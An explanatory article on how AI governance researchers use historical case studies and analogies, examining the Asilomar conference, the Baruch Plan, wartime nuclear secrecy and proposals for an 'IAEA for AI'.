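# Historical case studies and technology analogies in AI governance research

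## What the method is and why AI governance researchers use it

AI governance research is the study of laws, institutions and agreements that might guide how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Historical comparison is one of its methods. Researchers look at how governments, scientists and companies dealt with an earlier technology, most often nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, and ask what that experience implies for AI.

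People tend to choose historical cases that match their concerns about AI. Julia Morse, a political scientist, described this pattern for the Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future?* (2025), a talk on borrowing from such cases. People who fear an AI arms race turn to nuclear institutions. Those troubled by uncertainty want a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Others have looked for models in particle physics, civil aviation and financial regulation. Morse also cautioned that each of these bodies grew out of its own political circumstances, many of which fit AI badly.

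### Case study, analogy, metaphor, precedent

A *case study* is a detailed investigation of one past episode to learn how and why it turned out as it did. Leo Szilard's attempt to keep research on nuclear fission secret would make a good subject. In the spring of 1939 Szilard, an émigré physicist, urged his colleagues to stop publishing new findings on fission. They refused because they wanted the credit. He then proposed that journals accept papers, to establish who had found what first, but hold back the sensitive ones until it was safe to print them. Some journals did so. In the Soviet Union, however, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that the *Physical Review* had fewer papers on fission than before, took this as confirmation of how serious nuclear weapons could be, and pressed Moscow harder. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on three historical cases in Issues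 in Science and Technology, tells this story. So far, the story involves no claim about AI.

An *analogy* is a comparison used to infer something about one thing, in this case AI, from its likeness to another. For example, one might reason that because armed forces took decades to absorb electricity, and AI resembles electricity in having uses almost everywhere, armed forces will also take a long time to absorb AI. An article excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a set of course readings, argues along these lines. American electrification took off only in the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb, and the US Navy needed about fifteen years to integrate radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The inference holds only if similar obstacles slow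 the adoption of AI.

A *metaphor* describes one thing in terms of another and may carry an analogy without stating it. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives this as one of several examples from official rhetoric. The phrase contains no explicit conclusion, but a listener can easily draw one, such as that the state should pay, that there is a finish line, or that whoever crosses it first wins.

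A *precedent* is a past case cited as a reason to think that something can, should or should not be done. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example in *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators in the United States pool anonymous incident reports through Mitre, a non-profit research body, so that no company has to admit an incident directly to a rival or a regulator. Frank thinks AI companies could share incidents in a similar way, so he is using the case as a precedent for what people *should* do. The Bennett School (2020) at Cambridge uses the UN Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for what people *can* do, arguing that states reached agreement at a time at least as dangerous as the present, so agreement on AI need not be hopeless. A precedent for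 possibility requires less evidence, because one case is enough to show that something has happened once, but that case is much weaker evidence of whether it was worth doing.

### The argument inside a historical lesson

A lesson from history joins a case study to an analogy. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The episode happened as the researcher describes it.
2. The action contributed to the outcome.
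3. AI resembles the case in the features on which that effect depended.
4. Comparable cases do not point the other way.

The causal premise depends on a *counterfactual*, what would have happened if nobody had taken the action. The premise about resemblance can fail because of *disanalogies*, differences between the past case and AI that may stop the lesson from applying. Nuclear reactors and data centres differ in thousands of ways, but only the differences that affect the mechanism matter.

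The argument "inspections limited the spread of nuclear weapons, so inspections could limit dangerous AI" depends on four claims. The first is that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected nuclear facilities for diversion to weapons, and that nuclear weapons spread less than people expected. (In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned of 10, 15 or 20 nuclear nations by the end of 1964; AI Safety Fundamentals counts nine nuclear-armed states as of 2023.) The second is that inspections helped limit the spread, alongside the alliances, export controls and sanctions that governments used at the same time. The third is that AI has an equivalent of enriched uranium and plutonium, which inspectors track because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one of them. The fourth is that the nuclear case is not an exception, which researchers can check by looking at other inspection regimes, such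 as the one for chemical weapons, and at bans that held without inspectors.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so at least one is probably false even though each is likely to be true on its own. The conclusion could still be right, because there may be good reasons to inspect AI developers that don't depend on the comparison with uranium.

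### Why researchers turn to history

Researchers cannot run a controlled trial of an international treaty as they can of a drug, because they cannot observe the same world without the treaty. The results can also take decades to appear, as they did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field by Matthijs Maas, lists other tools, including historical case studies, theory, abstract models and wargames. A wargame can reproduce the exact situation that worries its designers, but the players know that it is a game. Historical case studies show how officials acted when they faced real rivals and their careers were at stake, though the situation was not quite the one of interest.

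People also make decisions about AI before the evidence is available. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports proposals from 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that Congress consider independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but small ones cannot.

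No AI industry has lived under a compulsory pause of this kind, so researchers cannot check the claim directly. But other industries have lived under licensing and audits, and researchers can find out whether those rules drove out small firms. They can also use past cases to assess voluntary agreements, such as the accord to "self-police" that the laboratories had signed at the White House on 29 September. Issues in Science and Technology concludes from early nuclear research, genetic engineering and the polygraph that voluntary restraint by researchers has rarely, if ever, been enough. Three cases are weak support for such a broad conclusion, but AI's own history offered even less evidence when the accord was signed.

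Another reason to use historical case studies is that powerful people already argue from history, whether or not anybody has studied it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "earned that trust because we acted to hold their makers to account", and that AI should meet the same standard. This is a causal claim about three industries, and researchers can check each part of it, including whether the public does trust nuclear energy.

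Two months earlier, speakers at the UN had used the Industrial Revolution to make opposing points about AI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman told the Security Council that AI could become "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray". A day before, Donald Trump had called AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" as a reason not to stifle its growth. The Industrial Revolution brought both upheaval and growth, so neither man got the history wrong, but each emphasized a different part of it.

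Some researchers therefore choose their cases because other people are already citing them. Vermeer (2024) examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, and says the main reason for choosing them is that influential actors want to copy parts of how governments and others handled them. This is a sensible way to be useful to policymakers, but it means the sample reflects what politicians and executives happen to remember.

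History may also help people imagine a future very unlike the present. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a workshop in Washington in June 2024 where Robert Lempert and colleagues tried this. They gave twelve business leaders, policymakers and technologists two hopeful scenarios for 2045 and asked them to work backwards to the policies that might lead there, a technique called backcasting. Participants also received three historical case studies, on machines that displaced workers, on electricity and economic growth, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The organisers thought the history both widened the discussion and kept it realistic, but they had not designed the workshop to measure this and recommended that future workshops do so.

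### Who does this work, and how they learn it

The field is small and spread across a handful of organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published Katja Grace's report on the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting where biologists drew up rules for genetic engineering. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in Oxford, published Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Vermeer works at RAND, an American policy research organisation with long experience of nuclear strategy. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the research non-profit Rethink Priorities have also worked on AI governance. A few scholars study the comparisons themselves. Sophia Hatz has reviewed academic work that draws on nuclear history,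 and Maas has surveyed the analogies people use for AI.

Many newcomers first encounter the method in a course. AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for work on AI safety, has a compilation of excerpts from five works. Three of these are the Baruch Plan study, the article on electricity, and a chapter from a 2019 book on nuclear proliferation. The chapter distinguishes measures that keep states from being able to build a bomb from measures that give them less reason to want one. The other two excerpts teach the method best because each compares a success with a failure.

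Paul Scharre, in a chapter from *Army of None*, asks why European powers did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War but did bomb each other's cities. He argues that both sides could understand "no gas" as a limit without negotiating it, whereas limits on bombing required fine distinctions about targets. Fear of retaliation also mattered. Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had none to retaliate with. Cass Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol, which largely ended the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol, which did little about greenhouse gases. According to Sunstein, the United States would gain by complying with Montreal even if no other country did, but would lose by complying with Kyoto even if every other country did. The comparison makes it harder to attribute Montreal's success to skilful diplomacy.

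Excerpts convey conclusions better than they convey evidence. Someone who reads only the compilation learns what Scharre and Sunstein think, but little about how to check whether they are right.

A historical case study takes several skills that one person seldom has. A researcher needs to find records from the time (minutes, memoranda, letters, draft treaties) and compare them with the memoirs that the same people wrote later. Ideally the records come from more than one side. A researcher who studied Szilard's scheme to keep fission research out of journals using only American records would find the journals that agreed to withhold articles, but would miss the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov. The researcher also has to understand both the older technology and AI well enough to see what regulators can control, and to consider what else might explain the result, as a social scientist would.

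Even a careful comparison can go wrong if the history behind it is weak. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay, and that states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. Commentators often say that nuclear technology has a clear line of this kind and that AI has none. If the paper is right, the difference is smaller than they suggest, and anyone who rejected the nuclear comparison on those grounds has dismissed a useful case.

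A historian may spend years on one episode and usually starts from the period, asking what people knew and what they thought they were doing. A newcomer starts from a question about AI and looks for episodes that bear on it, often during a research fellowship of a few months. The newcomer will rely mostly on published histories, mostly in English. In the 1990s, for example, American nuclear scientists worked with Chinese and Russian counterparts on securing nuclear material. A fellow who reads neither Chinese nor Russian can still study those exchanges, but will get mainly the American side and should tell the reader so. It also helps to decide in advance how to judge success, for example by whether the exchanges took place and whether secrets leaked, because almost any outcome can look like a success afterwards.

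Such a project is unlikely to improve on the historians' account of what happened. It is more likely to contribute to the causal claim, which historians do not always spell out, and to the resemblance to AI, which most of them had no reason to consider. *The historical parallels preliminary reflection*, a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2025, lists nuclear weapons, early twentieth-century naval warfare, wartime strategic bombing and the railway and telegraph among the well-understood examples, and suggests studying less familiar ones. However, the well-understood cases are easier for a beginner in one respect, because historians have already done the archive work and argued over it.

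## Two studies in detail: the Asilomar conference and the Baruch Plan

Two reports written for people who work on AI show how much effort it takes to establish what happened and what caused it, the first two premises of a historical lesson. One report is about the Asilomar conference, a meeting of biologists that many people remember as a success, and the other is about the Baruch Plan, a diplomatic proposal that failed.

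### What happened at Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. The result was recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced from different organisms. They planned to put it into *E. coli* next, which lives in the human intestine. When Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course, one of the teachers, Bob Pollack, telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

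In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. The biologists there voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the hazards and to publish the letter. The Academy formed a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, California, with some lawyers, journalists and officials. They ended the moratorium, recommended precautions matched to each experiment's risk, and advised against a class of experiments for the time being. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants and relaxed them over the years as no serious harm appeared.

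This account comes from *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), which draws on histories, documents of the time and Grace's interviews with Berg and David Baltimore, who both organised the meeting. They were recalling events from forty years earlier, so the written record matters. Accounts still differ on some points, including the purpose of a smaller Asilomar meeting held before the famous one. Berg told Grace that it dealt with the dangers of tumour viruses, while *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes it as a response to worries about recombinant DNA. If Berg is right, biologists were already discussing laboratory hazards before the new technique alarmed them, which would help explain why they reacted so quickly.

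### Six reasons for pessimism

Grace wanted to know whether AI safety work was unrealistically ambitious. She asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, which features of such work made it look unpromising to him, and then checked whether Asilomar shared six of them. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) explains that few successful efforts to reduce a risk seem to have these features. That would justify pessimism about AI safety work if the reason is that such efforts fail, but not if hardly anybody makes them.

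| Feature | What Grace found at Asilomar | Comparison with AI in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel risk | Partly. The organisms were new, but mutants and introduced species posed similar problems | AI risk more novel |
| Little concern among eminent scientists | No. Leading biologists ran the effort, though others objected | Concern about AI weaker |
| Complex prediction | Yes. Experts relied on intuition and speculation | Neither clearly simpler |
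| Solution useful only against this risk | Mostly, except for better laboratory safety | Hard to compare |
| Little feedback | Yes. Nobody can easily recall a pathogen after its release | Similar |
| Action fifteen years or more ahead | No. The worry was about experiments already on the agenda | The largest difference |

Asilomar is therefore not evidence that people can prepare for a distant danger that most experts dismiss. But it resembles the situation with AI more closely now than when Grace wrote. In 2015, AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk. By 2023, as Blue and Hogan recount, the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had backed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The audits and pauses that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 are for the next models, not for models fifteen years away.

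### Whether Asilomar worked

Grace applied several tests to the conference rather than asking only whether it succeeded. The predictions of danger were mostly wrong, since recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. It is harder to say whether they were reasonable in 1975. Scientists still disagree, and people who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster was likely, only that a small chance of it was worth guarding against.

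The actions largely achieved their immediate aims. Everyone observed the moratorium, including people who disagreed with it. The conference reached agreement, which the organisers had not expected. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Biologists also bred strains of *E. coli* meant to die outside the laboratory, though these proved hardier than people believed. Grace warns against reading too much into this record because she chose these actions after the fact for their importance, which is a mild form of selection bias.

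For AI, the most important question is whether the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. In Grace's hypothetical example, organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and safety rules halve the chance of an escape. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, there are about six outbreaks a year instead of twelve, so the rules halve the harm. If the first escape destroys civilisation, the rules only delay it, from an average of one month to two.

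The starting rate of escapes matters as much as their severity. If escapes happened once in 500 years, halving the rate would add 500 years to the average wait, and the same rules would be well worth having. Judging Asilomar's precautions against an extreme organism would require knowing how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories that followed them. Grace suggests that somebody could investigate this, but did not do so herself.

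She also considers what would have happened if the scientists had thought the experiments were more dangerous. They could have moved many experiments into stricter categories, because the guidelines already had several levels. It is much less clear that they would have shut down the field. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe while worrying about everyone else's. A significant minority held that nobody should ever restrict science, and many attendees badly wanted to keep the government out. The scientists had accepted a pause of about seven months on some experiments, which is weak evidence that they would have accepted a permanent halt.

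Laboratory safety did improve. Researchers had been entering the field without training in handling microorganisms, and Asilomar forced them to learn. This was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Baltimore also said that worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural ones, which are likely still more effective.

### What caused the restraint

Biologists' compliance is easier to show than their reasons for it. NIH funding is an obvious reason to follow the guidelines, but it doesn't explain why everybody observed the earlier moratorium, which nobody enforced. In different parts of her report, Grace offers two explanations for why companies complied: they faced social pressure, and they had strong incentives to comply and more money than universities to spend on safety. Anyone who wants AI companies to restrain themselves would need to know which of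 these mattered more, because social pressure may not work in a more competitive industry.

The claim that Asilomar averted regulation has a similar weakness. No federal regulation followed, although the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily imposed its own ban. Many participants had hoped that restraint would keep legislators away, and a law professor's talk on legal liability on the last night frightened them into producing recommendations the next day. So restraint plausibly helped. However, Congress later took an interest in banning the research, and Berg thought the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban. If he is right, legislators might have held back even without the conference.

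Most of this evidence is participants' accounts of what they thought had mattered. Grace acknowledges this and calls her judgements the best she can offer.

### Asilomar as a model

Blue and Hogan object to how people have since used the conference. They think the Asilomar model puts technical experts in charge of deciding what the problem is, limits discussion to safety, and leaves the public to accept the results. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. The objection is stronger for AI than for biology, because publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, while many of the people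 behind the AI principles had money in AI. Berg himself wrote in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for this approach.

These criticisms don't contradict Grace's findings about the moratorium. Blue and Hogan judge the conference by who took part and what they could discuss, whereas Grace mainly judged it by its effect on risk. These two standards may conflict. The critics object to the conference's focus on scientific questions, but Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that this focus was largely why it succeeded.

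Later meetings at Asilomar have been broader. At a reunion in 2000, scientists, lawyers, ethicists and historians agreed that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had grown. The fiftieth anniversary meeting, in February 2025, took up subjects the original had left out. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes discussions of biological weapons, organisms designed for release into soil and water, and AI in biology. One example was Evo 2, an AI model whose developers had excluded human viral pathogens from its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the data back and posted the new version online. The 1975 meeting concentrated on laboratory containment, which made sense then but does little to control bacteria that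 farmers spread over millions of acres or software that anyone can copy.

The 2025 meeting ended without a joint statement. Over the next three months, its participants produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of attendees. This fits the view that a wider agenda makes agreement harder, though biotechnology had also become a much larger and more commercial field by then.

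### From Bohr to Baruch

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study an attempt to go well beyond voluntary restraint. Between 1944 and 1946, scientists and officials proposed putting atomic energy under binding international regulation or ownership, which people then called *international control*. Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case partly because, as with AI, rival states were competing over a fast-moving technology.

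The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the first of these proposals in 1944, while the American bomb was still secret. He urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about it and start negotiating. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, recommended sharing the science but not the manufacturing details, with international inspections. In November 1945, after Hiroshima, Bush proposed doing this in stages. Countries would share basic research, then admit inspectors, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department took a modified version to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

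The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. It assumed that inspections would not be enough, so it proposed that a UN authority own all the uranium mines and carry out every activity with military uses. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left far behind if the arrangement collapsed. The plan also relied heavily on "denaturing", a proposed way to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs, which turned out not to work.

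President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His plan, presented in June, left mining to private companies, required a survey of Soviet resources at the outset, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. A few days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months, keep the veto, and punish violations under their own laws. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

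Zaidi and Dafoe are most struck by how far the idea got. The only country with atomic bombs officially proposed to give them up. They attribute this to the shock of the weapon and to a feeling, after a terrible war, that ordinary politics had failed. But support was often shallow. Some officials backed negotiations because they were popular and because they expected they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks broke down. Others kept changing their minds. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise in return for atomic cooperation, and dropped this condition only in September 1945, just before he retired.

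The process was muddled as well. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress found him acceptable, and soon regretted it. Scientists who might have examined the plans more critically were busy fighting over who should control atomic energy within the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts can have great influence on policy, but need to understand politics to keep it. Oppenheimer shaped the most important plan of 1946, but he had already made such a poor impression on Truman that he had little say in what happened next.

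### Why the plan failed, and what one failure can teach

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was *overdetermined*. It had several causes, any of which might have been enough, so removing one would probably not have saved the plan.

Any sequence of steps would have favoured one side, and the sequence in Baruch's plan favoured the United States. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspection was also a problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have learned where to aim an attack on the Soviet programme. Meanwhile, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason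 to give it up.

Better drafting would not have solved these problems. The changes that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have made a difference are remote ones, such as Stalin's death in 1945, a rough balance of power between the two countries, or far greater fear of an arms race. The plan's failure therefore does not show that Baruch's tougher terms ruined a workable agreement, because the milder version would probably have failed too. It also does not show that international ownership of a dangerous technology could never work, because the plan was never put into practice.

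The verdict depends heavily on Stalin, about whom the evidence is thinnest. Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States because, they say, there is relatively little historical work on the Soviet side. Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, but he said it forty years later. The study also relies mostly on other historians' books, which is sensible for a project of this kind but leaves room for mistakes. For example, it says Truman considered a preventive strike in 1953 after a Soviet hydrogen bomb test, although he had left office months before that test. The error does not affect the main argument, but it is a reason to check details before repeating them.

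The outcome of a single case is also weak evidence about what generally happens, because one large shock might have changed it. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore study the decisions along the way, such as how officials formed beliefs, what information reached them and why they changed their minds. One failed treaty involves dozens of such decisions, and a researcher can often trace in the documents how one led to another.

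This helps, but the decisions are not independent of one another. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, appears in most of the episodes about secrecy, so they may reflect his approach more than secrecy in general.

### Three lessons about secrecy

Secrecy is a good test of what case studies can establish, because three studies of it cover overlapping events and reach different conclusions. Grace's second report is about Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried to keep fission research out of the journals. People had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, and Grace wanted to find out whether this was true.

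In 1934 Szilard had secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one reaction set off others. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how the patent was meant to help, since patents usually make things more public. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's conclusions, it is unclear whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and the patent accomplished neither.

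Szilard's later campaign to keep results unpublished was more successful. It probably slowed the German bomb project, though this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI adds that the campaign largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing how many neutrons fission releases. But that paper appeared in April 1939, and AI Impacts, drawing on the same report by Grace, says Szilard was leading the push for secrecy in May 1940. The French paper seems to have defeated the campaign's main purpose without ending it.

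Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, compares the programmes of all five major powers that tried to build a bomb during the war, which he calls "something of a natural experiment". His chronology makes Szilard's task of suppressing the idea of a neutron chain reaction look harder, because the idea became obvious once fission was known. Only two people had thought of it in the six years before 1939, but once news of fission came out, Joliot-Curie, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi each arrived at it within about a week.

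Ord also gives examples of information failing to reach people on the same side. Scientists in the American programme went two years without realising that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons, until British scientists explained it. When the British sent over their most advanced report, the head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

Zaidi and Dafoe come to the most negative conclusion about secrecy. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought it could happen much sooner, but the Manhattan Project's secrecy rules prevented them from making their case, and Truman believed Groves. The Soviet Union built a bomb in four years. Because of secrecy, the American military also misjudged how many bombs it had. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had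 only about seven at the end of that year.

These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Grace asked whether scientists could slow down an enemy by withholding papers. Ord studied what it took to build the bomb, so a leak to a rival and an unread report both matter to him. Zaidi and Dafoe studied how a government made decisions after it had the weapon, where secrecy also kept its own planners uninformed. Szilard experienced both sides of secrecy. In 1939 he pressed other physicists to keep their results secret, and by 1945 Groves's rules were stopping him from warning officials how soon the Soviet Union might have a bomb.

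## When a lesson from another technology applies to AI

Secrecy misled Truman's government about the atomic bomb. Whether it would also mislead a government about AI depends on the third premise of a historical lesson, that AI resembles the earlier case in the features that produced the effect.

Zaidi and Dafoe address this premise at the start of their study of the Baruch Plan. They name five similarities between early nuclear technology and a powerful future technology such as AI. Policymakers took nuclear technology seriously as soon as they learned of it. Its effects were so uncertain that people debated them widely, including the ethics. Many influential people thought it could end humanity. States competed over it, and the science behind it was complex and moving fast. Zaidi and Dafoe also list eleven disanalogies, seven about the technology and four about the historical setting.

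| Feature | Nuclear technology, 1943–1951 | AI, as it looked in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States | Mostly private companies |
| Secrecy | Strict, though scientists knew the basic science | Research international and largely public |
| Economic use and spread | Value unclear, few sites | In use worldwide, with lower barriers to entry |
| How visible the risks are | Easy to understand | Accident risks subtle or fantastic-seeming |
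| Preventing accidents | Probably easier | Harder, because AI systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Tests and missiles visible from outside | Harder, and supply controls more disruptive |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit |
| Public mood | The end of a catastrophic war | No comparable war |
| Example of the danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Perhaps none before governments have to act |
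| Relations between great powers | Recent allies with incompatible economic systems | Interests less directly opposed |
| What the powers knew of each other | Little | Much more |

Counting five against eleven doesn't settle whether a lesson applies to AI, because the same feature of AI can matter more for one lesson than for another. AI's economic value has little effect on whether secrecy misleads officials, but it greatly affects whether a country would agree to stop developing AI.

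Some of the differences, such as secrecy, have also changed since 2021. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A government that judged AI by what it could see on the market would now underestimate it, so the lesson about secrecy has become more relevant, though it still doesn't transfer exactly. Truman's officials were badly informed because their own government's rules stopped people from talking to one another, and looser classification would have helped. A government today may be badly informed because a company hasn't told it something, and a duty to report would help with that. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models.

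The barriers to building frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models, have risen. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), OpenAI used about 10,000 times more computing power to train GPT-4 than GPT-2, and another jump of that size is possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of advanced chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, so only a handful of companies could attempt it. In this respect frontier AI has become more like nuclear technology, though smaller models have not.

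It is harder to judge how visible AI's dangers are. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That month a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Governments take the risks more seriously than they did in 2021. But AI has produced nothing as unmistakable as the ruins of Hiroshima, and the leaders' requests were much milder than the American offer in 1946 to give up atomic bombs. This is roughly what we would expect if the shock of the bomb made such radical proposals possible.

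### Matching the model to the kind of AI

Vermeer deals with this uncertainty by making the lessons conditional. In the RAND report, Vermeer compares four technologies on features that affected how people governed them, then asks which combination of those features AI might turn out to have.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
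| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Whether a technology's lessons apply to AI depends on which period of its history is considered. Vermeer calls the internet low-risk because its early developers foresaw no danger to human safety or national security, and describes genetic engineering as it was around the time of Asilomar. It also depends on how much people agree about the risks. Nearly everyone agreed that nuclear war would be catastrophic, while the consensus on genetic engineering has weakened.

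Vermeer thinks parts of nuclear governance could work for AI if it poses grave risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, and if rival countries agree on which risks to avoid. If AI turns out to pose little risk, governments could mostly leave it to technical communities that set standards by consensus, as they did with the internet.

The worst combination is AI that is both dangerous and cheap to build. Vermeer cites encryption as a warning to governments that might want to restrict such AI tightly. US export controls failed to stop cryptographic software from spreading, and free-speech protections made the legal basis for restricting it doubtful. Vermeer prefers the model of genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules.

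That model has a mixed record, however. Biologists followed the moratorium of 1974, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first babies from edited embryos, despite official rules and repeated public warnings. Some other researchers knew about the work and didn't stop it. Vermeer attributes the earlier success partly to a small community discussing a narrow safety question. By 2018 the field had more people, more money and an ethical dispute that technical advice could not resolve. Commercial AI looks more like the situation in 2018.

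The conditional method is clearly better than asking whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons, because it identifies what would have to be true for each model to work. But each model rests on the history of one technology, so nobody can tell which of that technology's features made the model work. Vermeer notes that the features that point towards nuclear governance could also describe automated vehicles. If so, those features alone can't justify an international inspectorate.

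### An "IAEA for AI"

Academics, companies and political leaders began proposing an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023. In Belfield's detailed version, the agency would set safety standards, check that developers meet them, and help countries share in the benefits of AI. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) adds an emergency centre that would spread information quickly and help countries ask for assistance. Sharing the benefits is meant to make inspections acceptable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that states submit to nuclear inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

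Nuclear inspections depend on things inspectors can count or measure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a system centred on accounting for nuclear material, supported by seals, cameras and site visits. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. Inspectors compare the records with what they measure, and any shortfall needs explaining. They can also count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and test samples of the uranium to see how enriched it is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that there is no equivalent for AI capabilities. Inspectors can weigh uranium without being as skilled as the engineers who enriched it, but testers may miss what an AI system can do if it is more capable than they are.

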